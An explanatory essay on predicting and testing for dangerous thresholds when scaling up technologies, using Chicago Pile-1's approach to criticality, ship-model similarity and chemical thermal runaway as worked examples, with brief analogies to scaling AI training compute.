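# Theory-driven prediction and stepwise testing when scaling up a new technology

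## Two ways to find a dangerous threshold

Scaling up a technology means making it larger, faster or more powerful than any earlier version, for example, by building a bigger reactor core, flying an aircraft at a higher speed, or training an AI model with more computation. Most increases in scale produce more of what the smaller version already did, but some cause an abrupt change that can be dangerous. Developers have to decide whether each increase is safe before they make it, when all the direct evidence comes from smaller scales.

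The *control parameter* is the quantity that the developer raises. A *threshold* is the value of a quantity at which the system's behaviour changes abruptly or a danger begins. Nuclear engineers call the worst of these changes "cliff edge effects". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards for nuclear plants, defines a cliff edge effect in its glossary as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small deviation in a parameter abruptly tips a facility from one state into another.

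Developers have two broad ways to find a threshold without crossing it by accident. In *theory-driven prediction*, they use a model of the mechanism to calculate where the threshold lies before anyone reaches it. In *stepwise testing*, they raise the control parameter in increments and measure the result before each further increase. Both methods need some theory because both depend on *extrapolation*, which means inferring behaviour outside the range that anyone has measured. In stepwise testing, developers extrapolate over a shorter distance, from the last measurement to the next step.

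Careful developers add two precautions. One is a *safety margin*, the distance they keep between the operating point and the estimated threshold. (The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency calls safety margin "a fuzzy term" and notes that some analysts measure it from the regulator's acceptance limit to the point where a barrier fails.) The other is a *hold point*, a stage at which scaling stops until someone has made and accepted specified measurements. Under the IAEA's *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*, a new plant goes through milder conditions before harsher ones, from tests without nuclear fuel to fuel loading, first criticality, low power and then rising power. Staff review the results of each stage before starting the next, and at a hold point the operator should also obtain the regulator's agreement. The same guide rules out any test that analysts have not examined beforehand and found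 safe, so stepwise testing in the nuclear industry stays within conditions already predicted to be safe.

### How a chain of events crosses a threshold

The simplest mechanism with a sharp threshold is a chain in which each event can cause more events of the same kind. In a reactor, a neutron splits a nucleus (fission), which releases more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new events that each event causes. For reactors, the University of Idaho textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The chain dies out when k is below 1, sustains itself when k is exactly 1 (*criticality*), and grows when k is above 1.

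The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook for reactor staff, gives an example that starts with 100 neutrons and k = 0.6. The next generation has 60 neutrons, then 36, 22, 13 and so on, and by the eleventh generation none are left. All the generations add up to 250 neutrons, or 2.5 for every neutron at the start.

The general formula takes two lines. One starting event leads on average to a total of

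T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying T by k gives the same series without its first term, so T − kT = 1, and therefore T = 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.9, one starting event produces 10 events in total, including itself. At k = 0.99, it produces 100. Above 1, the series has no finite sum. At k = 1.01, just past the threshold, each starting event has on average fewer than three descendants in the hundredth generation but about 21,000 in the thousandth. The growth continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as the fuel running out or an operator inserting a control rod.

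Suppose now that a developer enlarges a system in equal steps, and that each step happens to add 0.1 to k.

| k | Total events per starting event | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.25 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.33 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 times |
| 1.0 | no limit | |

Four enlargements in a row go well, and none more than doubles the output, but after the fifth the output has no upper limit. With smaller steps of 0.01, the last safe step still only doubles the output, from 50 to 100, and the next step reaches criticality. Whatever the step size, if one step doubles the output, another equal increase in k will bring the system to k = 1.

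That warning is useful only to someone who knows the formula. In an exercise in the Department of Energy's handbook, an operator withdraws control rods, which absorb neutrons, two inches at a time. The neutron counter starts at 50 counts per second and then reads 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and 500. An operator who knows how the count depends on k can calculate that the reactor will go critical at about 13 inches, so another two-inch step would overshoot. An observer without a theory would see only that the count rose gradually for five steps and then jumped somewhat on the sixth.

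"Abrupt" can also describe how a whole technology arrives, a meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that nuclear weapons were also a sudden advance in the history of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace attributes that jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy; critical mass explains almost none of it. The critical mass threshold applies to a single pile of fissile material, which is nearly inert until it is large enough and then reacts faster than the people assembling it can. Writers who compare AI to a pile usually mean this kind of threshold, with a system's ability to improve itself in place of the neutrons. Whether AI has such a threshold is a separate question from how suddenly the technology as a whole arrives,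 and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

### Trend lines, fitted laws and models of the mechanism

Forecasts of a threshold come in three grades, according to what the forecaster knows.

The weakest is a *trend line*, which extends a series of past measurements, usually over time. It is reliable beyond the data only if whatever drove the trend continues unchanged, and the line contains no information about whether it will. In AI, the control parameter that developers have most often raised is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent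 acceleration in pretraining loss*. On the scale that OpenAI uses, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Extending the first line through 2026 would have given about a seventh of that rate.

Different measures of AI ability can also show different trends over the same period. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, several measures start rising faster around the time developers began to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Another index, built from coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, fits a single straight line throughout. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training had not focused on that kind of work. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but nobody could have inferred it from the trend lines in advance.

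A *fitted law* is a step up from a trend line. It is a formula that relates the outcome to the control parameter, with constants chosen to match measurements. The scaling laws of AI, which relate loss to compute, model size and data, are examples. The developer can put a planned scale into the formula to get a forecast, whereas a trend line takes only a date. The forecaster has to assume that the formula keeps the same form at the new scale and that no new process sets in on the way there. A close fit to the existing data is poor evidence for either assumption. For example, a cubic curve passes exactly through the first four totals in the table above, from k = 0.5 to k = 0.8. Extended to k = 0.9, it gives 8, which is tolerably close to the true figure of 10. Extended to k = 1, it gives about 13, but the true total has no limit. Accurate forecasts of runs that were not used in the fit are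 better evidence, but even these cover only the scales that the developer has reached.

Prediction is also difficult when the law describes one quantity and the danger lies in another. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. General strength is not the same as a particular dangerous ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss enters a certain range, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*). A smooth curve can locate a threshold only if someone has learned by other means where on the curve the threshold falls.

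The strongest grade is a *model of the mechanism*, in which the forecaster calculates the threshold from its causes. Reactor physicists calculate k by multiplying six factors that describe what happens to neutrons over one generation. These account for the extra neutrons from fissions by fast neutrons, the share of neutrons that escape capture while slowing down, the share of slow neutrons that the fuel absorbs, the number of new neutrons per absorption in the fuel, and the shares of fast and of slow neutrons that do not leak out of the core. A larger core leaks a smaller share of its neutrons, which is why k depends on the core's size. With values for the six factors, a physicist can calculate the size at which k reaches 1 without having seen a critical reactor.

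A tester can also use such a model to choose the right quantity to plot. The total number of events, T, rises steeply near the threshold, and no particular value of T marks criticality. Its inverse, 1/T, equals 1 − k, which falls to zero exactly at the threshold, so the tester can plot 1/T and extrapolate to the point where it reaches zero.

But the forecaster needs a complete list of causes and accurate values. The same error matters more near a threshold. If a physicist calculates k = 0.9 and could be wrong by 0.01 either way, the total lies between about 9 and 11. If the calculated figure is 0.99, with the same possible error, the total could be as low as 50 or have no limit. A safety margin therefore has to be wider than the error in the calculation, and stepwise tests can help the developer estimate that error. The IAEA uses "bias" for a model's tendency to predict too high or too low,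 and "model calibration" for comparing its predictions with measurements and correcting the bias. Each measured step can serve as such a comparison if someone wrote down the prediction beforehand.

### Four questions about any threshold

How much weight prediction and testing can bear depends on the technology. Four questions settle most of it.

The mechanism behind a dangerous threshold is known for a nuclear chain reaction, but for many other systems it is known only in part or not at all. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes tipping points in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate, and calls them extremely difficult to predict before they are reached. As a partial solution, it reports work suggesting that generic warning signs may appear in a wide class of systems as they approach a threshold, whatever the details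 of the mechanism. Without a known mechanism, prediction has to rely on a fitted law or a trend line. Stepwise testing is still possible but much less valuable, because the tester does not know which measurement would reveal the danger.

Even a correct equation cannot locate a threshold if its constants are unknown, so theory-driven prediction depends on whether developers can measure the mechanism's parameters at small scale. The builders of Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, could learn a lot from piles far too small to go critical, because the way a nucleus absorbs a neutron does not depend on the size of the pile around it. If a parameter takes on its real value only at full size, developers have to guess it in their calculation, and the first full-size test is also the first measurement of that parameter.

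Each step in a testing programme carries some chance of crossing the threshold. If crossing it only breaks a test rig, the developer learns where the threshold is and can build another rig, which is an ordinary way to do engineering. If crossing it could kill many people or do irreversible damage, the developer would find the threshold too late to prevent the harm, so the case for taking the step has to rest on calculation.

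The details of the mechanism can matter more than the position of the threshold in determining whether a warning leaves time to act. Most fission neutrons emerge at once, but a small share emerge later, from the decay of fission products with half-lives of about a quarter of a second to almost a minute. The Department of Energy puts this share at 0.65 per cent for uranium-235. As long as k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, exceeds 1 by less than roughly that amount, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the chain reaction by themselves. Its growth then depends on the delayed neutrons, which makes it slow enough for operators to control. For plutonium-239 the share is only 0.20 per cent, so a reactor using it has the same threshold, k = 1, but the controllable band above it is less than a third as wide, which leaves less room for error.

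Each measurement also takes time. After each rod withdrawal, the neutron population usually needs one or two minutes to settle at its new level, and according to the handbook, this wait gets longer as the reactor approaches criticality. An operator who reads the counter too soon gets too low a figure and concludes that the threshold is further away than it is.

If the mechanism is known, the developer can calculate a limit and stay well below it, even when nobody would survive an overshoot. If the mechanism is unknown but an overshoot would be survivable, the developer can find the threshold by crossing it. When the mechanism is unknown and an overshoot would be catastrophic, neither method gives good grounds for the next increase, however many earlier ones went well.

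## Predicting a threshold and approaching it in steps in the first nuclear reactor

The builders of Chicago Pile-1 predicted a threshold, approached it in steps, and kept their measurements. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and a team at the University of Chicago calculated roughly how large a pile of uranium and graphite would have to be for k to reach 1. They then stacked the pile in a squash court under the university stadium, measuring as they went, and it went critical on 2 December. Fermi wrote a secret report on the experiment within weeks, and it came out in 1952 as *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*.

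The graphite slowed the neutrons down. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) explains that a slow neutron that hits a nucleus of the rare uranium-235 is over 200 times as likely to split it as one that hits a uranium-238 nucleus is to be captured. Spreading lumps of uranium through graphite, which absorbs few neutrons, therefore gives natural uranium a chance of sustaining a chain reaction. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946), which drew on interviews with the scientists, reports that when the measurements began in 1941, nobody knew whether any such arrangement could bring k above 1.

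### Measuring k in piles too small to go critical

Neutron absorption depends on the materials and their spacing, while leakage depends mainly on the size of the pile. Fermi's team started with the materials by estimating k∞, the multiplication factor of an infinite lattice (a regular arrangement of uranium lumps in graphite), from which no neutrons would leak. They found they could infer k∞ from a column about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres tall.

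They called such a column an *exponential pile*. They put a radium-beryllium neutron source near its base and placed indium foils, which become radioactive when neutrons strike them, at several heights above the source. They then measured the radioactivity of each foil. The neutron intensity fell exponentially with height, and the team wanted to find b, the distance over which it fell by a factor of e (about 2.72).

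In a column of that width, with k∞ exactly 1, leakage through the sides would make b equal to 57.8 centimetres. If the lattice produces more neutrons than it absorbs, the intensity falls more slowly and b is longer. For k∞ close to 1, the relation is

k∞ = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the effective width of the column, and L, the migration length, measures how far a neutron travels from birth to absorption. In exponential pile number 18, a was 256.9 centimetres, b was 62.74 centimetres and L² was 712 square centimetres. The bracket comes to 0.000045, so k∞ was 1.032. The column was far below criticality and could not have run away. Yet b was about five centimetres longer than it would have been if k∞ were 1, which was enough to show that a large enough pile of the same material would sustain a chain reaction.

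The team tested three lattices in this way. Two contained uranium oxide, with different brands of graphite, and the third contained uranium metal. There was too little metal to fill a column, so the team replaced four layers of an oxide pile with metal and calculated the metal lattice's k∞ from the resulting change. The Smyth Report (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*), the U.S. government's official history of the bomb project, gives rounded k∞ values of 1.07 for the metal lattice and 1.03 and 1.04 for the two oxide lattices.

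These figures held for the real pile only if its materials were as pure as the samples, so the team also measured neutron absorption in each brand of graphite and in nine lots of the best brand. They put the best lots at the centre because an absorber's harmful effect grows with the square of the neutron density around it. Allardice and Trapnell count thirty experimental subcritical piles before the final one.

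### Deducting the leakage to get a critical size

The next step was to find the size at which the lattice's surplus of neutrons would just cover the leakage. Argonne National Laboratory, the successor to Fermi's laboratory, quotes a recollection by Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, of Fermi deriving the equation for critical size at a blackboard. For a sphere of radius R, the condition is

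k∞ − 1 = L²π²/R²

The left side is the surplus, and the right side is the leakage, which shrinks as the sphere grows. Putting the exponential results into this formula gives, for each lattice, the radius at which a sphere made entirely of that lattice would go critical.

| Lattice | b | k∞ | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide in Speer graphite | 62.7 cm | 1.032 | 4.7 m |
| Oxide in AGOT graphite | 64.5 cm | 1.039 | 4.1 m |
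| Metal in AGOT graphite | 71.1 cm | about 1.07 | 3.1 m |

The critical size depends on how far k∞ exceeds 1, so a small error in k∞ becomes a large error in the predicted size. The two brands of graphite changed k∞ by 0.7 per cent, but a sphere using the worse brand would need about 50 per cent more volume. *The Monte Carlo model of CP-1* (2023), from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), reconstructs the pile as a computer model and puts the uncertainty in most of the 1942 values of k∞ at up to 0.01. For the better oxide lattice, an error of 0.01 either way puts the critical radius anywhere from 3.7 to 4.8 metres. The larger sphere has more than twice the volume of the smaller one, so the builders could not have worked out from the theory when to stop, even though it was sound.

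The builders planned a sphere 26 feet (about 8 metres) across, in about 75 layers. The Smyth Report calls the design "deliberately generous". They also hung a tent of balloon cloth around the pile so that, if k turned out too low, they could seal it and pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons. Both precautions guarded against a pile that would not work, but a bigger design gave no protection against the more dangerous possibility that the pile would go critical early.

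The German project also misjudged how large a pile it needed for a given k∞. In April 1945 Werner Heisenberg's group built B8, a pile of uranium cubes in heavy water, which fell short of criticality. Heisenberg wrote afterwards that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) models the pile from surviving uranium and documents. The model's k∞ of 1.116 agrees with the German figure of 1.11, so the Germans had measured the lattice well. But B8 was small and leaked about 16 per cent of its neutrons, which left k at 0.94. Although this was only 6 per cent below the threshold, Park and colleagues calculate that the group would have needed about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water to reach criticality. Heisenberg had no more heavy water,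 so he could not enlarge the pile and discover his error.

### The countdown to zero

Fermi's team could enlarge their reactor. During construction they used a form of what reactor engineers now call the *inverse-multiplication plot*. Multiplication, M, is the total number of neutrons per starting neutron, including the starting one, and equals 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 at three stages of construction, M is 10, 20 and 50, and 1/M is 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

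Suppose the three stages came at layers 40, 45 and 48. Then 1/M fell by 0.01 per layer, and a straight line through the points reaches zero at layer 50. The tester can make this prediction without knowing M. A counter that detects a fixed but unknown share of the neutrons might read 300, 600 and 1,500 counts a minute, and a line through the inverses of those readings also reaches zero at layer 50.

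Chicago Pile-1 needed a correction because it had no separate neutron source. The team relied on neutrons from spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split on their own. Each new layer added uranium and therefore more of these neutrons, so the activity at the centre would have risen in proportion to the square of the radius even in a lattice with k∞ of exactly 1. To remove this effect, Fermi plotted R²/A, where R is the effective radius (the radius of a sphere that would leak as much as the real, flattened shape) and A is the activity of an indium foil near the centre. R²/A would stay constant in a lattice with k∞ of 1, but it falls to zero at the critical size in a lattice that can go critical.

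The last column below gives the layer at which a straight line through each row and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layers built | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The pile reached criticality at about layer 56. The early forecasts put the threshold seven layers too early, which was an error in the safe direction. The error was partly due to geometry. As a pile grows, each extra layer reduces leakage by less than the one before, so the curve flattens as it falls, and a straight line extended from its steeper part reaches zero too early. In a system where each step added more than the last, extending a straight line would put the threshold too late.

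Without Fermi's correction for size, a plot of 1/A through the first two rows would have wrongly forecast criticality at layer 32, when the pile already had 29 layers. A team that stopped for that false alarm would have lost time and might have trusted the next alarm less.

Allardice and Trapnell write that, days before the pile was finished, Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick". The table supports a slightly weaker claim. Straight-line extrapolation came within two or three layers of the critical point once the pile had 45 to 51 layers, and within one layer only near the end. Fermi drew a curve, which may have been more accurate.

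The daily routine kept each step safe while the forecast was still rough. The team left a foil in the pile every night and measured it in the morning, and a neutron counter with an alarm ran throughout in the eleventh layer. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, they slid strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into slots in the pile. Any one strip could keep the finished pile below criticality. Once a day they removed the strips, took a measurement, and put them back. Because the strips were in place during stacking, a stacking mistake could not by itself have started a chain reaction. CEA's *Simulation of the CP-1 model* (2023) notes that this kind of approach is now customary when operators start up a reactor.

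### An error in the dangerous direction

The Smyth Report says that the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had required, and concludes that the values of k from the exponential piles had been too low. Underestimating k is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the pile then goes critical earlier than expected.

In his report, Fermi calculated what the exponential results implied for the mixture of lattices in the finished pile, and concluded that they had underestimated k∞ by about 0.003 or 0.004. The exponential results correspond to a critical radius of about 3.67 metres, and the pile went critical at an effective radius of 3.55 metres. The planned sphere had a radius of 3.96 metres. The measurements were therefore only about 3 per cent out in radius, and most of the gap between the plan and the threshold was a margin the builders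 had deliberately added to guard against failure.

The prediction was impressive, but building the whole sphere before testing it would still have been risky. Assuming the missing layers would have been as good as those already in place, which is slightly optimistic, the leakage formula gives the full sphere a k of about 1.01 with the cadmium out. The team stopped at layer 57, about one layer past the threshold, where k was 1.0006.

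Modern work agrees with the 1942 measurements but is not fully independent of them. Zoia, Gagnepain and Mancusi (2025), in *The Chicago Piles unearthed*, simulated the pile in full three-dimensional detail, and their curve for the approach to criticality matches Fermi's fairly well. But nobody has a complete record of the impurities in the graphite, so the researchers adjusted the amount of boron in the model until it reproduced Fermi's values of k∞. The match is therefore good evidence for the leakage calculation and the countdown, but little evidence for k∞ itself.

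### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

A person can control a pile by hand when its reproduction factor is 1.0006, but nobody could at 1.01. The difference is due to the *delayed neutrons*, the 0.65 per cent of fission neutrons that emerge late. The rest, the *prompt neutrons*, take about a thousandth of a second in a graphite pile to slow down, diffuse through the graphite and cause the next fission.

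When k is only slightly above 1, the intensity's growth rate per second is roughly (k − 1) divided by the average time between generations. If all neutrons were prompt, that time would be 0.001 seconds. At k = 1.0006, the growth rate would then be 0.0006/0.001 = 0.6 per second, and the intensity would double every 1.2 seconds.

The few delayed neutrons appear about 13 seconds late on average, which raises the average time between generations to about 0.0065 × 13 + 0.001, or 0.086 seconds. The growth rate drops to 0.007 per second, and the doubling time becomes about 100 seconds. This estimate is crude because it replaces delays of very different lengths with a single average. Fermi observed a doubling roughly every minute with all the cadmium out.

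Delayed neutrons slowed the growth in intensity enough for the control equipment to respond. The safety rods took about two seconds to drop into the pile, and the motor-driven regulating rod took about 20 seconds. At the observed rate, the intensity grew by about a quarter in 20 seconds, whereas with prompt neutrons alone it would have grown more than 100,000-fold in that time.

This protection ends at a second threshold, *prompt criticality*, where the prompt neutrons are enough by themselves to sustain the chain reaction. For uranium-235 it lies at a k of about 1.0065. Chicago Pile-1, at 1.0006, was less than a tenth of the way from 1 to that threshold. The full sphere, at about 1.01, would have been past it. With every rod out, its intensity would have doubled about every fifth of a second and grown roughly a thousandfold while the safety rods were falling. Preventing this would have depended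 on the operators noticing the reaction starting before they got the last rod out, though they probably would have.

### The runs of 2 and 12 December

On the morning of 2 December the team began to withdraw the last cadmium rod in stages. The pile already had more than the critical number of layers, so the position of this rod now determined how close it was to criticality. In Allardice and Trapnell's account, George Weil pulled the rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The neutron count rose, and Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where he expected the trace to level off, which it did. Weil then pulled the rod out by another foot, then by six inches, and continued in steps into the afternoon, pausing after each move for the count to settle and for Fermi to calculate. Before the final move, of one foot, Fermi told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. He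 then calculated the rate of rise at intervals with a slide rule. Once the rate stayed constant, he knew that the growth was exponential and the reaction was sustaining itself.

Each step was therefore a test of the theory as well as a move towards the threshold. If the trace had levelled off in the wrong place, the team would have had a warning while the pile was still subcritical. (The account relies on participants' memories four years later, and it is an admiring one, so the claim that Fermi got every reading right may be a little tidy.)

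The operators had several ways to stop the pile. Weights would pull in the safety rods if the neutron intensity passed a set limit. Three detectors measured the intensity, and any one of them could trigger all the rods. That morning, a rod slammed into the pile unintentionally because someone had set its limit too low. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding another emergency rod, and three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it.

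The decision to stop building at layer 57 did more for safety than the axe, the best-known detail of the day. At that size, the intensity would have doubled only about once a minute even if Weil had pulled the rod all the way out and nobody had reacted. Near the critical position, the intensity changed even more slowly. Fermi measured a time constant of about four hours with one of the control strips one centimetre from its critical position. The team found it so easy to hold the intensity steady by hand that they seldom used their automatic regulator.

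The run lasted 28 minutes and reached about half a watt. Fermi reported that the automatic safety device ended it at that level, but Allardice and Trapnell wrote that Fermi ordered the emergency rod in. On 12 December the team ran the pile at about 200 watts for roughly 45 minutes. They went no higher because the pile had no radiation shield, and they had to keep the dose outside the building well below what they considered tolerable.

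Fermi had persuaded Compton beforehand that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, who still called it a gamble to conduct "a possibly catastrophic experiment in one of the most densely populated areas" of the country. As far as the known physics went, the layer-by-layer measurements had removed most of that gamble. What remained was the chance that k itself would change as the intensity rose, through some process that a nearly idle pile could not reveal. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise the same possibility in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, where they use the pile in an argument about AI.)

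The December runs could reveal little about how heat affected the reactor. Running at 200 watts for 45 minutes releases only enough energy to warm 350 tonnes of graphite by about two thousandths of a degree. To measure the effect of temperature on k, the team had to open a window, let the pile cool by about 10 degrees, and see how far they had to move a control rod to compensate. CEA's *Sensitivity analysis of the CP-1 model* (2023) reports that k fell by about 0.00003 for each degree of warming. This was fortunate, because a pile that lost k as it warmed would tend to slow itself down. About 20 degrees of warming would have cancelled the whole excess of 0.0006. But the measurement required a working reactor, so the team had gone critical before they had this result.

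According to *Critical Assemblies* (2021), physicists had no experimental check on prompt criticality, in which prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction, until early 1945, when the laboratory at Los Alamos had enough enriched uranium. The Chicago team did not need to test it, because a reactor never has to become prompt critical.

The programme could not avoid high power, which was its purpose. The production reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, ran at 250 megawatts, more than a million times the output of the 12 December run. At that level the fuel gets hot, the reactor needs cooling, and fission products build up inside it. One of those products, xenon, later surprised the operators at Hanford. The manufacturer DuPont was already negotiating to design and build the plant while Fermi's team was still stacking graphite. By the end of February 1943 Fermi's team had shut Chicago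 Pile-1 down for good, and they reused its bricks in a second pile outside the city.

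## Working out from small tests what happens at full size

Fermi's team could learn about a large pile from small ones because they knew which quantities changed with size and which did not. Other developers need the same kind of knowledge before they can use a model ship, a laboratory flask or a small AI training run to predict how the full-size version will behave.

The general principle, called *similarity*, is that two systems of the same shape but different size behave alike when the dimensionless numbers that govern them are equal. A dimensionless number is a ratio whose units cancel, so its value is the same whether lengths are measured in metres or feet. The multiplication factor k is one example.

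### Which numbers have to match

In 1914, the American physicist Edgar Buckingham published a general method for finding these numbers, now known as the *Buckingham pi theorem*. Suppose a problem involves n quantities, and their units combine m basic units, such as the metre, kilogram and second. Any law connecting the quantities then reduces to a law connecting n − m dimensionless numbers.

A ship shows why. The drag F on its hull depends on its speed U, its length L, the density of water ρ, gravity g, and the water's viscosity ν, which measures how strongly water resists being sheared. That makes six quantities and three basic units. A law of nature cannot depend on the units people choose, so we can choose units in which L, U and ρ all equal 1. The unit of length is then the length of the ship, and the unit of time is how long the ship takes to travel that far. In these units the other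 three quantities have the values

F/(ρU²L²), gL/U² and ν/(UL)

L, U and ρ have dropped out, so the law can only relate these three numbers. Engineers usually invert two of them. U/√(gL) is the *Froude number*, which governs the waves a hull makes, and UL/ν is the *Reynolds number*, which governs friction. If a model and a ship have the same shape and the same Froude and Reynolds numbers, they also have the same F/(ρU²L²), so one measurement on the model gives the drag on the ship.

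The theorem does not determine which quantities belong on the list. An engineer who leaves out viscosity will get a law that looks complete but has one dimensionless number too few, and the mistake will not show up in the algebra.

### Froude's ship models

The English engineer William Froude began towing model hulls in the 1860s, but he could not match both the Froude number and the Reynolds number of a full-size ship at once. If a ship is 100 metres long and travels at 10 metres per second, a 4-metre model has the same Froude number at 2 metres per second, but its Reynolds number is then 125 times too low. To match the Reynolds number in water, he would have had to tow the model at 250 metres per second. Matching both would have required a liquid 125 times less viscous than water, and no practical liquid comes close.

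Froude tested model hulls at speeds where their wave pattern matched the full-size ship's, and calculated friction separately. He towed flat planks to learn how friction varies with length and speed, used the results to calculate the model's friction, and subtracted that from the measured drag. He scaled up only the remainder, which grows with the cube of the length at equal Froude numbers, and then added the friction he had calculated for the full-size hull.

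With plausible modern figures, the 4-metre model might have 19 newtons of friction and 10 of wave drag. The wave drag scales up by 25³, or 15,625, to about 156 kilonewtons. Friction on the ship is about 143 kilonewtons, so the total is about 300. Scaling up all 29 newtons by the same factor would give about 450 kilonewtons, about 50% more. In 1871 Froude had a naval vessel, HMS *Greyhound*, towed at sea, and the drag was close to what he had predicted from his model.

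His method depends on a theory that friction and wave-making hardly affect each other. When that theory is wrong, the ship is usually slower or burns more fuel than planned. A chemist who scales up a reaction from a flask has the same kind of problem, with worse consequences.

### Heat made in a volume and lost through a surface

Many useful reactions are exothermic, meaning they give off heat. Every litre of the mixture produces heat, but heat escapes only through the walls. Doubling every dimension of a vessel multiplies its volume by eight and its surface by four, so each litre has half as much wall to lose heat through. Warmer mixtures also react faster and produce still more heat, a feedback called *thermal runaway*.

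In the 1920s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out when it begins. He assumed that the whole mixture is at one temperature, which is roughly true of a well-stirred liquid. The temperature is steady when heat production equals heat loss:

V H Z e^(−E/RT) = h S (T − Tₐ)

On the left, V is the volume of the mixture, H is the heat each unit of volume can release, and Z sets the overall speed of the reaction. E is the activation energy, which is the energy molecules need to react, R is the gas constant, and T is the temperature of the mixture in kelvin. On the right, h is the heat that passes through each unit of wall area per degree of temperature difference, S is the wall area, and Tₐ is the temperature of the surroundings.

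On a graph against temperature T, heat production is a curve that gets steeper and heat loss is a straight line. In a small vessel they cross, and the mixture settles at the lower crossing. If it warms a little above that point, it loses heat faster than it produces it and cools back. In a larger vessel the line is flatter relative to the curve. At the threshold size, the line just touches the curve. Above that size, the mixture produces heat faster than it loses it at every temperature it reaches, so it keeps heating up until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts.

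We can find the threshold by writing D for RTₐ²/E, which is the rise in temperature that multiplies the reaction rate by about 2.72 (the number e). Let p be the heat production per kilogram at the temperature of the surroundings, w the heat loss per kilogram per degree, and θ the temperature rise divided by D. For small rises, the balance becomes

p e^θ = w D θ

The maximum of θe^(−θ) is 1/e, at θ = 1. A steady temperature therefore exists only if p is less than about 0.37wD, and the hottest stable mixture is only about D warmer than its surroundings. With E = 133 kilojoules per mole and surroundings at 127°C, D is 10 degrees, so a thermometer would show little sign of trouble until the mixture was very near the threshold.

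The loss rate w is much higher in laboratory glassware than in a factory reactor. *Why Reactions Run Away*, a paper by Etchells from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives 3 to 6 watts per kilogram per degree for ordinary glassware and typically 0.5 for a reactor of 2.5 cubic metres. With D at 10 degrees, the limit on p is at least 11 watts per kilogram in the glassware and about 1.8 in the reactor. A mixture that produces 3 watts per kilogram would therefore run away in the reactor, but in the flask it would warm by only about one degree and might even need heating to keep the reaction going.

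### The Frank-Kamenetskii parameter

Semenov's assumption fails for a heap of powder or a vessel of still gas, where the middle gets hotter than the edge. In the 1930s his student David Frank-Kamenetskii treated the case where heat reaches the surface only by conduction. Everything that matters then combines into one dimensionless number:

δ = (E/RTₐ²) × (H Z a²/κ) × e^(−E/RTₐ)

Here κ is the material's thermal conductivity, and a is its half-thickness or radius. The other symbols mean the same as before. Size enters as a², so doubling the radius quadruples δ. Above a critical value of δ, no steady temperature exists. That value is 0.88 for a wide flat slab, 2 for a long cylinder and 3.32 for a sphere (*Impulsive Spot Heating and Thermal Explosion of Interstellar Grains Revisited*, 2015). It is highest for the sphere because a sphere loses heat in every direction.

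The example is a long cylinder of powder that produces 8 watts of heat per cubic metre when it is at the temperature of its surroundings. The powder's thermal conductivity is 0.1 watts per metre per degree, and D is again 10 degrees. Only the radius changes from row to row.

| Radius | δ | Steady temperature rise at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.02 | 0.05°C |
| 10 cm | 0.08 | 0.2°C |
| 20 cm | 0.32 | 0.9°C |
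| 40 cm | 1.28 | 4.5°C |
| 80 cm | 5.12 | none: runaway |

At the threshold radius of 50 centimetres, the centre is only 14 degrees warmer than the surroundings. Someone who extended the trend in the first four rows would forecast a seemingly harmless rise of about 20 degrees at 80 centimetres.

A short test could also miss the danger. If each cubic metre takes 600 kilojoules to warm by one degree, the 80-centimetre cylinder would warm by only about one degree on the first day and take at least nine days to run away.

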